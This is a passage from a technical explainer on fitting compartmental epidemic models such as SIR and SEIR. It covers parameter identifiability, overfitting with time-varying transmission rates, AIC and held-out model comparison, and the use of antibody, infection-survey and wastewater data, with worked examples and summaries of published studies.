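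They also proved that measuring one more compartment never lowers σ or raises μ, and that knowing a parameter in advance never lowers σ. The second result requires the known value to be correct, but fixing a parameter at a wrong value raises σ just as much.

### More parameters, wider intervals

The Italian model has too many unknown parameters for us to tell which ones cause the problem. In *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*, Roosa and Chowell (2019) studied four models with fewer unknowns at a time. For each model, they generated 200 epidemics with Poisson noise around a known curve of daily cases. They then refitted the model to each epidemic, starting with one unknown parameter and adding others one at a time, while keeping the rest at their true values.

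| Model (Roosa and Chowell) | Parameters fitted together | One of them: true value and 95% interval | R: true value and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR, influenza | 3 | β: 0.56 (0.516 to 0.636) | 2.3 (2.286 to 2.317) |
| Influenza with asymptomatic and diagnosed cases | 5 | Share who fall ill: 0.60 (0.608 to 0.763) | 1.89 (less than 0.2 wide) |
| Ebola with hospital and funeral transmission | 5 | None identifiable | 2.685 (0.683 to 2.821) |
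| Zika in people and mosquitoes | 6 | Rate of leaving convalescence: 0.05 (0.047 to 0.573) | 1.486 (1.480 to 1.486) |

In the SEIR model, all three parameters were identifiable, and the infectious period was estimated at 3.6 to 4.5 days. In the larger influenza model, fitting four or more parameters together left none of them well identified, and the interval for the share of people who fall ill did not contain the true value. In the Zika model, a convalescent stage of 2 days could not be distinguished from one of 21 days.

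R was much more robust. Errors in its components can cancel out, as they did for β and γ in the example region, so R can be precise when its components are not. In the Ebola model, R was still precise with four unknown parameters, but with five its interval ran from 0.683 to 2.821, which is too wide to establish whether the outbreak will grow.

These results are close to a best case. Roosa and Chowell fixed the parameters they did not fit at their true values and started each search near the truth. In the SEIR model, every infection appeared in the data and the population size was known. Under those conditions, the share of people infected by the end of an epidemic determines R almost by itself, which probably explains why the interval for R was only 0.03 wide. When ρ, the fraction of infections reported, is unknown, that share can't be calculated from case counts alone.

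### What an outbreak reveals, and when

Case and colleagues were much less optimistic about R. They applied their measure δ to a simulated SIR outbreak with an unknown initial number of susceptible people. The data were daily test results from a sample of the population. They followed eight quantities as the data accumulated over 30 days and found three phases.

During exponential growth, the data quickly determine the growth rate and little else. In one outbreak, β was 1.25, the recovery rate was 0.2 and 60% of people were susceptible, which gives a growth rate of 1.25 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.55 per day and an R of 6.25. With 90% susceptible and β = 0.83, the growth rate would have been the same, but R would have been 4.2.

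As growth slows, the height and timing of the peak become clearer. By the peak, the true values of the growth rate, peak height and peak timing were each, on average, more than 20 times as probable as under the prior. The recovery rate gradually becomes clearer during the decline, which rules out some of the remaining combinations of parameter values. Of the eight quantities, β was the hardest to estimate. R and the final size were nearly as hard, and from about day 20 the recovery rate was better determined than either.

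More intensive testing early on would not have solved this problem. When Case and colleagues raised the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40, identifiability hardly improved. The same increase over a longer period helped considerably, because the missing information is in later parts of the curve.

They then varied the true transmission rate and the true number of susceptible people, each time using data up to the day after the peak. Smaller outbreaks were harder to learn from, even though they took longer to peak and so supplied more days of data. For the initial number of susceptible people, δ was slightly negative in a quarter of the cases. It is therefore harder to estimate what a region's measures achieved when the region controls an epidemic well.

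The two studies disagree about R mainly because Roosa and Chowell fixed the number of susceptible people, which is reasonable only for a new virus, while Case and colleagues had to estimate it. The good results for the peak come from simulations with constant transmission, where growth could slow only because susceptible people ran out. In a real region, people also change their behaviour, so a peak may arrive for reasons not reflected in the earlier data.

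### Two studies from 2026

*Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen, 2026) measured how often a fitting program returns the latent and infectious periods swapped. The study generated noise-free data with a latent period of 3.3 days and an infectious period of 10 days, then fitted the model from a million starting guesses. About 80% of the fits swapped the two values. Ten random starts would include at least one correct result only about 30% of the time, so a modeller who saw all ten agree might conclude that the solution was unique.

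In this example, a sensible limit would have exposed the mistake, because the swapped solution requires 2.1 times as many susceptible people as the population contains. But Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen warn that a constrained search may stop at the limit and never reach the correct solution.

Researchers rewrote the model in terms of quantities that the data determine uniquely, including the sum and product of the two rates. When they fitted all the parameters and starting values, just under 80% of searches on the new version converged, while the original hardly converged at all. Using exact formulas for the sensitivities raised the new version's rate to about 90%. The new version gives the values of the two periods but not which is which, so the modeller needs clinical evidence to tell them apart.

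The effective reproduction number does not depend on that choice. If the data are an unknown but constant share of infectious people, y, it equals

(y″ + ay′ + by) / (by)

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of y, a is the sum of the two rates and b is their product. For the example region during early growth, this gives (0.01 + 0.045 + 0.05) / 0.05 = 2.1. The formula works with the periods in either order and without knowing ρ. It still needs a and b, and early growth cannot supply them. With periods of 2 and 10 days the same curve gives 2.4, as in the first table. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen used only perfect data, and second derivatives of real daily counts are very noisy.

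Structural identifiability seems to matter even when data are very noisy, although Chen and colleagues suggested that it hardly does. In their own tests, Bayesian estimates improved when they fixed certain starting values, which made the model globally identifiable. A structural flaw also needs a different remedy than noise does, because more data of the same kind will not fix it.

The other study proposes a common scale. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, define a practical identifiability index as

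log₁₀(upper limit of the 95% interval / lower limit)

The index is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a parameter's upper limit to its lower limit, so an index of 1 means that the upper limit is ten times the lower one. It does not depend on the units, and it is the same for a rate and the corresponding duration. A parameter is classed as tightly constrained if its index is below 0.1, where the limits differ by less than about 26%, and as poorly constrained if its index is 1 or more. By this standard, the infectious period in Roosa and Chowell's SEIR model is tightly constrained, with an index of 0.09, and the convalescent stage in their Zika model is poorly constrained, with an index of 1.09.

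Karami and colleagues tested the index on growth curves and compartmental models, with 500 simulated datasets for each setting and 300 refits of each dataset. With the longest series, 104 of the 135 combinations of model, parameter, noise and set of unknowns were tightly constrained, 30 were weakly constrained and one was poorly constrained. The poorly constrained parameter was transmission from asymptomatic people in a model fitted only to symptomatic cases. Its index was still 1.26 after 100 days. When they fitted all three rates of the SEIR model, they needed between 30 and 70 days of data to bring the index of each below 1. Adding counts of infectious and recovered people considerably reduced the number of days needed.

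A low index can still be misleading. In 27 of the 104 tightly constrained combinations, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, even though the fitted model had generated the data. The share of combinations with this problem would probably be higher with real data and an imperfect model. The index measures only the width of an interval, so the modeller has to check coverage separately.

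In their analysis of the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, they fitted an SEIR model with an unknown reporting fraction to the daily cases. How precisely the data determined the parameters depended heavily on the assumed noise. Under Poisson noise, the index for the reporting fraction fell from 0.256 after 20 days to 0.01 after 63, which would mean that the data determined the fraction to within about 2%. Under negative binomial noise, the fraction became tightly constrained only at day 63, and by then the interval for the recovery rate extended down to zero, which makes that rate's index infinite.

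It is hard to believe that case counts alone determine the reporting fraction ρ to within 2%. The model holds transmission constant, but in the example region a 5% drift in transmission was enough to hide a twofold error in ρ. The index would be just as low if ρ were wrong by that much.

### Good predictions from poorly determined parameters

A model with poorly constrained parameters can still be useful for prediction. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) describe an earlier model of signalling inside cells that gave well-constrained predictions even though fitting had left its individual parameters very poorly constrained. Researchers call such models "sloppy". Their behaviour depends on a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. Asaduzzaman makes the same distinction for epidemics,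 where the data may identify a function of the parameters, such as one describing transmission, without identifying each parameter separately.

In the example region, the early growth rate is a stiff combination. All three pairs of periods in the first table predict that daily cases will quadruple in the next two weeks, which will be correct as long as growth continues unchanged. They also predict similar final sizes if nothing slows the epidemic, at 82%, 85% and 88% of the population.

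A change of policy can end that agreement. Suppose the region starts to isolate everyone five days after they become infectious. Infectious periods in the model are exponentially distributed, so this prevents 37% of transmission if the mean is 5 days, 49% if it is 7 and 61% if it is 10. R then falls to 1.33, 1.13 or 0.94, respectively. Isolation would end the epidemic in the last case but not in the other two, and the case counts from before the policy do not determine which mean is correct.

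Published models have the same weakness. *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission* (2022) describes a dengue model in which Kao and Eisenberg found two sets of parameters that fitted the case data about equally well but predicted very different numbers of cases after an intervention.

A modeller therefore has to test each prediction separately. One way is to calculate the prediction from every parameter set that the data have not excluded and report the whole range. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* (Simpson and Maclaren, 2024) presents a profile-likelihood workflow that links parameter estimates to predictions even when some parameters are non-identifiable. In the example region, this approach would give a narrow range for next week's cases and a wide one for the effect of isolation.

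The argument from sloppy models holds only under two conditions. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that there must be enough data to determine the stiff parameter combinations. The model's structure must also be close to the truth. *Predictive power of non-identifiable models* describes a test in which researchers simulated a four-step signalling chain and trained a two-step model on the output. Three of the model's five parameters remained very uncertain. Its 80% prediction band under new conditions was about as narrow as the correct model's, but its predictions were wrong.

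## How flexible transmission rates and extra compartments cause overfitting

Contact between people changed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a model with a constant transmission rate β could rarely follow a regional epidemic for long. Modellers therefore let β change over time, and many also added compartments. Both changes bring the model closer to past data but can worsen its predictions of new data, which is overfitting. If β(t) can take any value on any day, even the simple SIR model can match almost any case curve exactly, whether or not the rest of the model is right.

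### An exact fit to any curve

Let i(t) be the number of new infections per day, and suppose that it is always above zero. In the SIR model this number is βSI/N, so the equations for S and I become

dS/dt = −i

dI/dt = i − γI

Neither equation contains β any more, and both have simple solutions:

S(t) = S(0) − ∫ i(s) ds

I(t) = I(0)e^(−γt) + ∫ e^(−γ(t−s)) i(s) ds

The integrals run from 0 to t. The one for S adds up everyone infected so far, and the one for I weights each past infection by the chance that the person is still infectious. The modeller then only has to choose the transmission rate that produces the required number of infections:

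β(t) = N i(t) / (S(t) I(t))

An SIR model with this β(t) reproduces i(t) exactly. I(t) is always positive, so the formula fails only if the curve implies more infections than there were susceptible people. The formula works for any γ and, with one more step to calculate E, for the SEIR model with any σ. If the data are reported cases, the modeller divides them by ρ to get i(t), and any ρ works as long as susceptible people don't run out. After 50,000 reported cases in the example region, every ρ above 0.05 is still possible.

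Each choice leads to a different conclusion about the epidemic. Suppose infections grow at 0.10 per day for several weeks and then level off after a region imposes restrictions, while nearly everyone is still susceptible. The table shows three SIR models that fit this curve exactly.

| Assumed mean infectious period (days) | β during growth | β once infections are level | Estimated fall in transmission |
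|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% |

The case data give no reason to prefer any of the three estimates of what the restrictions achieved.

Hossain and Alam (2026) proved a corresponding result for daily counts in *Fractional Order or False Memory*. In the ordinary SIR model, for any recovery rate up to 1 per day and any starting number of infectious people, exactly one series of daily transmission rates reproduces the data, again provided that susceptible people don't run out. The model then has a free parameter for every data point.

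Such a fit reproduces the noise along with the epidemic. Suppose infections are level, the infectious period is 5 days, and the latest count is 20% too high by chance. An error of this size is ordinary in a region reporting 44 cases a day, where Poisson noise alone has a standard deviation of 15%. The exact fit raises the latest β by roughly 20%, from 0.20 to nearly 0.24. If the modeller carries 0.24 forward, the model predicts growth of about 4% a day, and after two weeks its forecast is about twice the true number of cases. A constant β fitted to the whole previous month would hardly have changed.

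Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2012), in *Extracting the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, proved a general theorem for data on the number of people currently infectious, f(t). A suitable β(t) exists if and only if

f′(t)/f(t) > −γ

at all times. The infectious population cannot shrink faster than it would if nobody caught the infection any more. With a 5-day infectious period, that allows falls of up to 18% a day, so most real data satisfy the condition. Pollicott and colleagues extended the result to models with a latent period, waning immunity, and births and deaths, and they warned of a serious danger of overfitting. The condition does rule out recovery rates that are too slow for the steepest fall in the data. *Studying the Recovery Procedure for the Time-dependent Transmission Rate(s) in Epidemic Models* (2013) lists a range of possible recovery rates among the useful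 results of this kind of calculation.

In this version of the problem, infinitely many transmission curves fit the same data, one for each starting value β(0) below some limit. Pollicott and colleagues calculated several of them for measles in England and Wales between 1948 and 1956. With high starting values, transmission appeared to rise over the years, and with low ones it stayed level. But every curve dipped in July and August and had strong cycles with one and three peaks a year, which the researchers linked to school terms and holidays. The data could therefore establish the seasonal timing of transmission but not its long-term trend. A modeller who lets β(t) vary freely can run the same check by trying several values of γ, ρ and S(0), then report only the features that all the resulting curves share.

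### Changes in testing that look like changes in transmission

When ascertainment rises, a model with a fixed ρ and a flexible β(t) attributes the extra cases to transmission.

If the example region's ascertainment fraction doubles over two weeks while infections stay level, the reproduction number estimated by the exact SEIR fit, ignoring reporting delays, rises from 1 to about 1.45 by the end of the two weeks. The estimate gradually returns to 1 in the weeks after testing stops expanding. A reader of the fitted curve would see a surge in transmission followed by a successful response, although neither took place.

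The modeller cannot detect the mistake from the quality of the fit, because the fit is perfect, but a second data series might reveal it. If cases double while admissions stay level, a model with one β(t) and fixed fractions cannot match both. But if the modeller also lets the hospitalisation fraction h vary freely, the model fits both series exactly, and its estimate of h halves. Each additional time-varying parameter can remove one such check.

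### Restraining the transmission rate

To avoid overfitting, modellers limit how β(t) can change. The simplest restriction is a step function, in which β is constant between a few dates, usually those of policy changes. Gallo and colleagues used such dates in their Italian model. Steps need few parameters, and each is easy to interpret, but the dates are an assumption. If people began to stay at home a week before a lockdown, a modeller who places the step on the day of the lockdown will attribute to it a change that had already begun. If a modeller tries many dates and keeps those that fit best, each date should count as a fitted parameter, because the data were used to choose it.

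A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that join at chosen points. To keep it from following noise, the modeller subtracts a penalty for curvature from the log-likelihood and maximises

ℓ − λ ∫ (d² ln β/dt²)² dt

A very large λ forces ln β into a straight line, while a small λ lets it bend with the data. Splines suit gradual changes in behaviour but smooth over sudden ones. They are also least reliable at the end of the series, where forecasts start, because there are no later data to correct them.

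In a random walk, each day's transmission rate equals the previous day's rate plus a random change:

ln β(t + 1) = ln β(t) + ε(t)

The changes ε(t) have mean zero and standard deviation τ. With τ = 0.05, β typically moves by about 5% a day, and after four weeks its 95% range runs from 0.60 to 1.68 times its starting value. Setting τ to zero gives a constant rate, while a very large τ allows the exact fit again. The modeller can estimate τ from the data, but the result depends on the observation model. If the counts are overdispersed and the modeller assumes Poisson noise, only a larger τ can account for the extra scatter, and β(t) then follows reporting errors from day to day.

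None of these methods explains why transmission changed, so none can predict the next change. To forecast, the modeller has to make a further assumption, such as that β will stay at its latest value.

### Behaviour that responds to deaths

Behavioural models replace the free curve with a rule. A simple version is

β(t) = β₀ / (1 + aP)

dP/dt = (deaths per day − P)/T

Here P is the daily number of deaths as people perceive it, T is the time they take to notice a change, and a is the strength of their response. People reduce their contacts as deaths rise, which lowers transmission, but they relax once deaths decline, and a new wave can follow. The model can therefore produce several waves with only three parameters for transmission.

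With a = 0.5 in the example region, transmission halves once people perceive two deaths a day. The reproduction number, which starts at 2.1, reaches 1 at 2.2 deaths a day, or roughly 500 infections. But a is hard to estimate from early data, because when the region has one death every ten days, the response lowers transmission by only about 5%, which noise easily hides.

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, measured how soon data can determine a population's response to risk. They simulated 100 epidemics with random disturbances using SEIRb, an SEIR model in which recent deaths reduce transmission. They then fitted SEIRb and an ordinary SEIR model with constant transmission to the daily deaths from the first 60, 120 or 365 days. They also fitted SEIRb to the deaths together with exact data on people's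 contact rates.

SEIRb recovered the initial transmission rate well at every stage. Its estimates of the strength and delay of the response were unreliable after 60 days of data and improved only once the data included the first wave. This held for perception delays from 20 to 200 days, because a slower response also makes the first wave last longer.

The table shows the error in projected deaths over the following year, compared with that of SEIRb fitted to 60 days of deaths.

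| Data used (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan) | SEIRb, deaths only | SEIRb, deaths and contact rates | SEIR, deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Reference | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| 120 days | 36% lower | 79% lower | 93% higher |
| 365 days | 82% lower | 82% lower | 36% lower |

After 60 days, the ordinary SEIR model predicted slightly better than the correct model, probably because it had one unknown parameter instead of three. It lost this advantage once behaviour began to affect the epidemic. It produced one large wave where the data had several, and more data made its estimate of the transmission rate more precise but further from the true value. This is underfitting, the opposite of the error caused by a freely varying β(t).

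The experiment favoured SEIRb because the same model had generated the data, the simulated surveillance counted every death, and most of the other parameters were known. Real populations also respond to news, school terms and fatigue, and the strength of their response may change between waves. A behavioural rule is still a useful alternative to a freely varying transmission rate because it can be tested against data from later waves.

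### How flexibility hides a wrong model

Hossain and Alam measured how quickly a more flexible transmission rate, β(t), weakens the evidence against a wrong model. They used fractional SIR models, which have memory, meaning that the rate of change depends on the epidemic's whole history as well as its current state. A model of order 1 is the ordinary SIR model, and lower orders give more memory. Many studies had found that orders below 1 fitted COVID-19 data better and had taken this as evidence of memory in the epidemic.

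The researchers simulated 120 days of an epidemic in a population of one million, with an order of 0.9, constant transmission and Poisson noise. They fitted models with other orders to 20 such datasets, dividing the period into one, two, four or eight equal intervals and allowing a separate β in each. The table gives the median gap in deviance (twice the difference in log-likelihood) between each wrong order and the best one.

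| Values of β allowed (Hossain and Alam) | Order 0.7 | Order 0.8 | Order 1 (ordinary SIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,316 | 1,273 | 22,417 |
| 2 | 4,335 | 1,005 | 22,279 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 306 | 20,870 |
| 8 | 455 | 120 | 19,418 |

For order 0.8, the evidence shrank by a factor of about ten. The exact-fit result implies that it would disappear with a separate β for every day. A gap of 120 is still far above 3.84, the usual threshold for rejecting a value, and the true order fitted best in all 20 datasets. But the data were unusually informative. When the researchers used negative binomial noise with φ = 10 and kept β constant, they rejected each wrong order in at most 2% of datasets, using 100 days of data that included the peak.

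The gap for the ordinary SIR model hardly shrank, probably because the data did not meet the one condition for an exact fit. The simulated infections added up to more than the population of one million. A fractional model allows this, but an ordinary SIR model would run out of susceptible people whatever its transmission rate.

Too little flexibility in the transmission rate also caused errors. Hossain and Alam simulated an ordinary SIR epidemic in which transmission fell by half around day 40, and fitted fractional models with a constant β. The best-fitting order was 0.80, even though the epidemic had no memory, because the lower order imitated the fall in transmission. If an extra parameter greatly improves the fit, modellers should therefore check whether the improvement remains when β(t) is moderately flexible.

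### Comparing models with AIC

Extra compartments usually bring extra parameters, and a model with more parameters can nearly always fit past data at least as well. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this:

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and ℓ is the maximum log-likelihood. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises ℓ by more than 1.

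Roda and colleagues (2020), in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, used AIC to compare an SIR and an SEIR model of confirmed cases in Wuhan, and the SIR model did much better. They concluded that predictions from more complex models may not be more reliable than those from simpler ones, and that non-identifiability was the main reason published predictions for the city varied so widely.

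The result means that the case counts contained too little information to justify estimating a latent period, not that COVID-19 has none. The choice of model still affects the estimate of R, which is 1.5 under SIR and 2.1 under SEIR in the example region. An SEIR model with a very short latent period behaves like an SIR model, so its best possible fit is at least as good. AIC can therefore favour SIR by at most 2 for each extra parameter. Any larger difference must come from limits on the latent period or from a search that missed the best fit.

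Other comparisons on Chinese data favoured more detailed models. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) combined AIC with measures of error and robustness and found that some models with extra compartments did better than SIR and SEIR. A research profile, ImmunoSensation's *Prof. Dr. Jan Hasenauer*, summarises a study that fitted several established models to early Wuhan case counts. The estimates were often unrealistic, and the intervals missed plausible values of critical parameters. This suggested that standard compartmental models can be too simple. A simple model may therefore have the best AIC and still give a wrong estimate of R.

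AIC also depends on the noise model. Hossain and Alam fitted their models to 40 days of US cases from spring 2020. Under Poisson noise, the deviance of the ordinary SIR model was about 2,800 higher than that of the best fractional model, so AIC would have overwhelmingly favoured the fractional model. But the counts scattered so widely that they divided all the deviance differences by an estimated dispersion of 1,878. This reduced the difference to 1.5, less than the penalty for the extra parameter.

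AIC has three further limits. Its penalty of 2 per parameter is justified only when the data determine every parameter reasonably well, which is often not the case for epidemic models. It is unclear how many parameters a random walk has, because τ is one number but controls a separate β for every day. AIC can only rank models fitted to the same data, so it cannot compare a model fitted to cases with one fitted to cases and deaths.

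### The 373-city model of China

AIC ranks candidate models but does not show whether any of them is good. To check this, a modeller can add a plain statistical model with no epidemic mechanism to the comparison. *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for networks of biological populations* (Li, Ionides and colleagues, 2023) did this for an influential 2020 model of the spread of COVID-19 between 373 Chinese cities, using about 11,000 daily counts of reported cases from 10 January to 8 February 2020.

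The original model had a likelihood of zero. Its travel data listed no arrivals in some small cities, so in the model the virus could never reach them, but some of them had reported cases. Li and colleagues added some travel to fix this and adjusted the measurement model. They then compared the revised model with two simple ones. One drew each city's daily counts independently from a negative binomial distribution, and the other also let each count depend on earlier ones. The AIC values in the table are calculated from each model's log-likelihood and parameter count.

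| Model (Li and colleagues) | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model with travel data repaired | 11 | −14,985 | 29,992 |
| Independent counts | 374 | −11,258 | 23,264 |
| Counts that depend on earlier counts | 375 | −10,825 | 22,401 |
| Epidemic model with random transmission, refitted | 15 | −9,088 | 18,206 |
| The same, with disease durations unchanged by lockdown | 13 | −9,117 | 18,259 |

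The repaired epidemic model did far worse than either plain model, even after the plain models were penalized for their hundreds of parameters. On average, the better plain model gave each count a probability about 1.45 times as high as the repaired model did.

Li and colleagues suspected that the epidemic model allowed too little random variation. They multiplied the transmission rate by random noise and refitted the parameters. The new version, with only 15 parameters, beat both plain models. Because the noise is independent from one moment to the next, it can explain erratic counts but cannot follow a trend as a free β(t) can.

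The version with the best AIC estimated an implausibly long duration of infection before the lockdown of 23 January and a much shorter one afterwards. Few cities had reported cases before lockdown, so the data barely determined the early parameters. Li and colleagues therefore required the latent and infectious periods to be the same before and after lockdown. This made AIC worse by 53, which by the usual rules is decisive evidence against the change, but they preferred the restricted version because its parameters were plausible.

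The repairs changed the model's main conclusion. In the original analysis, the estimated reproduction number fell from 2.38 to 0.98, a factor of 2.4. In the final version, it fell from 3.51 to 0.70, a factor of 5. The original interval after lockdown, 0.83 to 1.16, was consistent with a growing epidemic, but the new one, 0.65 to 0.77, is not. One weakness of the new estimate is that reporting delays put most infections from before the lockdown into the data after it, so the model can fit late cases with rapid early spread that nobody observed. Li and colleagues accept that another model might fit even better and lead to different conclusions.

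Comparing the models count by count also helped the researchers find errors in the data. Wherever the epidemic model did much worse than the plain one, they checked the count for that city and day, and found that some of the published numbers were wrong.

### Testing on held-out weeks

The most direct test for overfitting is to predict data that played no part in the fit. For a regional model, the procedure is:

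1. Fit each candidate to the data up to some date.
2. Predict the next few weeks and compare the predictions with what happened.
3. Move the date forward by a week or two, refit and repeat.
4. Choose a model from these results, then test it once on a later period that had no part in the choice.

Leaving out random days doesn't test forecasting, because a flexible transmission rate β(t) can fill in a missing Tuesday from Monday and Wednesday. Flexible models would score well because of the same flexibility that makes their forecasts unreliable. The fits should also use the data as they stood on each forecast date, because later revisions contain information that a forecaster would not have had.

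The model that fit the data best often did not predict best. *COVID-19 PREDICTION IN SOUTH AFRICA* compared three compartmental models. An extended SIR model fit reported cases best but was relatively poor at predicting changes in the trend. SAPHIRE, a more complex model, predicted held-out cases best, but its estimate of undetected infections shifted with the ascertainment rate that the modellers assumed at the start. The held-out data could not confirm the model's hidden states.

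In earlier work, Hossain and Alam tested fractional models on held-out data. The additional parameter, the fractional order, did not consistently improve forecasts for Bangladesh or the United States, and its best value differed between the two countries. They recommend choosing the order on one period and evaluating it on another, because any order can fit past data exactly when the transmission rate β(t) is free to vary.

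This test should also include a plain time-series model. *Modeling the COVID-19 epidemic in Croatia* (Lojić Kapetanović, Lukezić and colleagues, 2022) compared an extended SEIR model with the Heidler function, a curve engineers use to describe lightning strikes, and Holt-Winters smoothing, which extends recent levels, trends and repeating patterns. Neither of these methods models transmission. The SEIR model fitted the early epidemic well, but the Heidler function fitted it better. Holt-Winters gave accurate short-term predictions and depended least on values the researchers had to supply. If a compartmental model cannot forecast the next two weeks more accurately than such a method, its short-term forecasts are no evidence that it describes transmission correctly.

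Held-out tests are also limited, because a region may have only two or three waves. Forecasts made a week apart share most of their data, so twenty of them provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests. Testing a model on weeks of steady growth also doesn't show how it handles a turning point. Li and colleagues prefer the likelihood for small datasets like theirs because it uses every count. A particle filter calculates the likelihood by predicting each day from the days before, so a higher likelihood does reflect better predictions, but the modeller chose the parameters using the whole series.

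### When the extra compartments are needed

Some questions require a model with extra compartments. Suppose that 15% of the example region's residents are over 70, that they account for 80% of deaths, and that the region vaccinates 90% of them with a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths. Ignoring any effect on transmission, total deaths fall by 65%. A model without age groups has to spread the same doses evenly over the population, so it predicts a fall of only 12%. It might forecast next week's deaths better than an age-structured model and still be useless for planning the vaccination campaign.

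Similarly, a model with a single hospital compartment cannot estimate how many intensive-care beds a region needs if the share of patients who need intensive care is changing. A model that treated Connecticut as one population also could not have assessed measures to protect its nursing homes.

Overfitting depends less on the number of compartments than on how many parameters the modeller fits to the data. Splitting the latent stage into two equal stages makes its timing more realistic without adding a parameter. An SEIR model with a latent period fixed from clinical studies has no more unknown rates than an SIR model. The Warwick model of the UK likewise used hospital delays taken from patient records, not estimated from the regional counts.

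Each added mechanism should be tested against a simpler model. *An iterated block particle filter for inference on coupled dynamic systems* (2022) compared a simpler alternative with models that linked several populations. In simulated data where the populations really were linked, the method could reject the simpler model, but on actual data the linked models showed no advantage. A modeller who needs age groups or wards for a policy question can make a similar comparison by summing the detailed model's predictions and checking whether the totals are as accurate as a simple model's on held-out weeks. If they are clearly less accurate, the modeller should fix more of the detailed model's parameters, or find the fault in its structure, before using it to compare policies.

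## Using outside data and other regions to narrow the estimates

A region's own counts barely constrain some parameters, especially the ascertainment fraction ρ, which case data determine only after much of the population has been infected. Modellers can get more information from studies that measure something the counts miss and from other regions' counts, although either source can also make an estimate precise but wrong.

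| Outside source | What it helps to determine | Main new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody survey | Total infections, and so ρ and the fatality rate | Fading antibodies, false positives, unrepresentative samples |
| Random-sample infection survey | Current infections, whatever the testing policy | Refusals, few positives, people who test positive after they stop being infectious |
| Clinical studies | Latent period, hospital stay, risk of death in hospital | Patients unlike the region's own, medians mistaken for means |
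| Wastewater | Growth or decline of infections | Unknown and changing amount of virus per infected person |
| Mobility data | Timing of changes in contact | Unknown link between movement and transmission |

### Antibody surveys

Suppose that a first wave has just ended in the example region with 20,000 reported cases, and that 56 people in a random sample of 700 have antibodies. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 10%, or 60,000 to 100,000 infections. The central estimate is

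ρ = 20,000 / 80,000 = 0.25

and the range runs from 0.20 to 0.33. Four times as many blood samples would halve the survey's error and narrow the range to between 0.22 and 0.29. The survey also gives a fatality rate. If 344 people have died, the rate is 0.43%, with a range of 0.34% to 0.57%.

In a full fit, the modeller can treat the survey as one more data series and compare the 56 positives with the number the model predicts. With ρ = 0.5, the model would produce only 40,000 infections and predict 28 positives, so 56 would be extremely unlikely. This comparison works even if the transmission rate β(t) is free to vary. A modeller who also used the survey to choose a prior for ρ would be counting it twice.

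Antibodies take time to appear after infection. In the model of England's seven health regions by Knock and colleagues, the share of people with antibodies lagged two weeks behind the share infected. *Real-time modelling of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in England 2020-2023* (Birrell, Blake and colleagues, 2024) allowed 25 days. The choice between these delays hardly matters after a wave, but while infections are growing at 0.09 per day, it changes the estimate of ρ by a factor of 2.7.

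Antibodies also fade. If a fifth of the infected people in the example no longer tested positive, the survey would find 6.4% and the estimate of ρ would rise to 0.31. Birrell and colleagues saw signs of this with the first test that England's blood service used. From November 2020 they had results from a second test, which detects a longer-lasting response and does not react to vaccination. False positives matter most when infection is rare. If 1% of people have been infected and the test wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about half of the positive results are false.

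The sample may also be unrepresentative. Knock and colleagues used blood donors aged 17 to 65. During lockdown, few people other than key workers could easily reach a donation centre, and key workers were more likely to have been infected.

### Random-sample infection surveys

From April 2020, Britain's Office for National Statistics invited randomly chosen households to take regular PCR tests, which detect current infection. Birrell and colleagues added the results to their model because deaths had become too rare to be informative, with fewer than five in England on 19 August 2020. They left out case counts, whose trends depended on who could get a test. The survey also covered younger people, about whom deaths provide little information. With the survey data, they could estimate eleven parameters per region for differences in susceptibility, up from three.

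People can test positive after they stop being infectious, so Birrell and colleagues had to split the recovered group into those who still test positive and those who do not. Suppose people in the example region test positive for an average of 10 days after they stop being infectious. Twice as many people then test positive as are infectious when infections grow at 0.10 per day, and five times as many when infections shrink at 0.05 per day. A modeller who treated every positive as infectious would therefore underestimate how fast the epidemic declines.

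The invitations were random, but some groups were less likely to accept, even when offered payment. Birrell and colleagues used survey estimates that corrected for differences in age, sex and region. Chance error from small counts is harder to correct. If 2,000 people in the example region would test positive, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 10 of them on average, but could easily contain 5 or 15.

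Without such a survey, a modeller can try to track ρ using routine surveillance counts. Přibylová, Eclerová and colleagues (2023), in *Using real-time ascertainment rate estimate from infection and hospitalization dataset*, did this for the Czech Republic with positive tests and hospital admissions. But those two series determine only the ratio of the hospitalisation risk to ρ, so the risk must come from another source.

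### Wastewater and mobility

Infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they take a test. The concentration in wastewater is roughly the number of infected people times an unknown constant, so wastewater, like hospital admissions, cannot determine ρ. But it can help distinguish a change in ρ from a change in transmission. If testing expands and cases double while the wastewater signal stays level, the extra cases were probably detected because of the added testing.

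This works only while the constant does not change. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) list several things that can disturb the signal, including water flow, dilution, and changes in how much virus people shed. They compared samples from 36 treatment plants with COVID-19 admissions in Virginia's five health regions between October 2021 and December 2023. During surges, wastewater often helped predict admissions, but at other times the relationship weakened or reversed.

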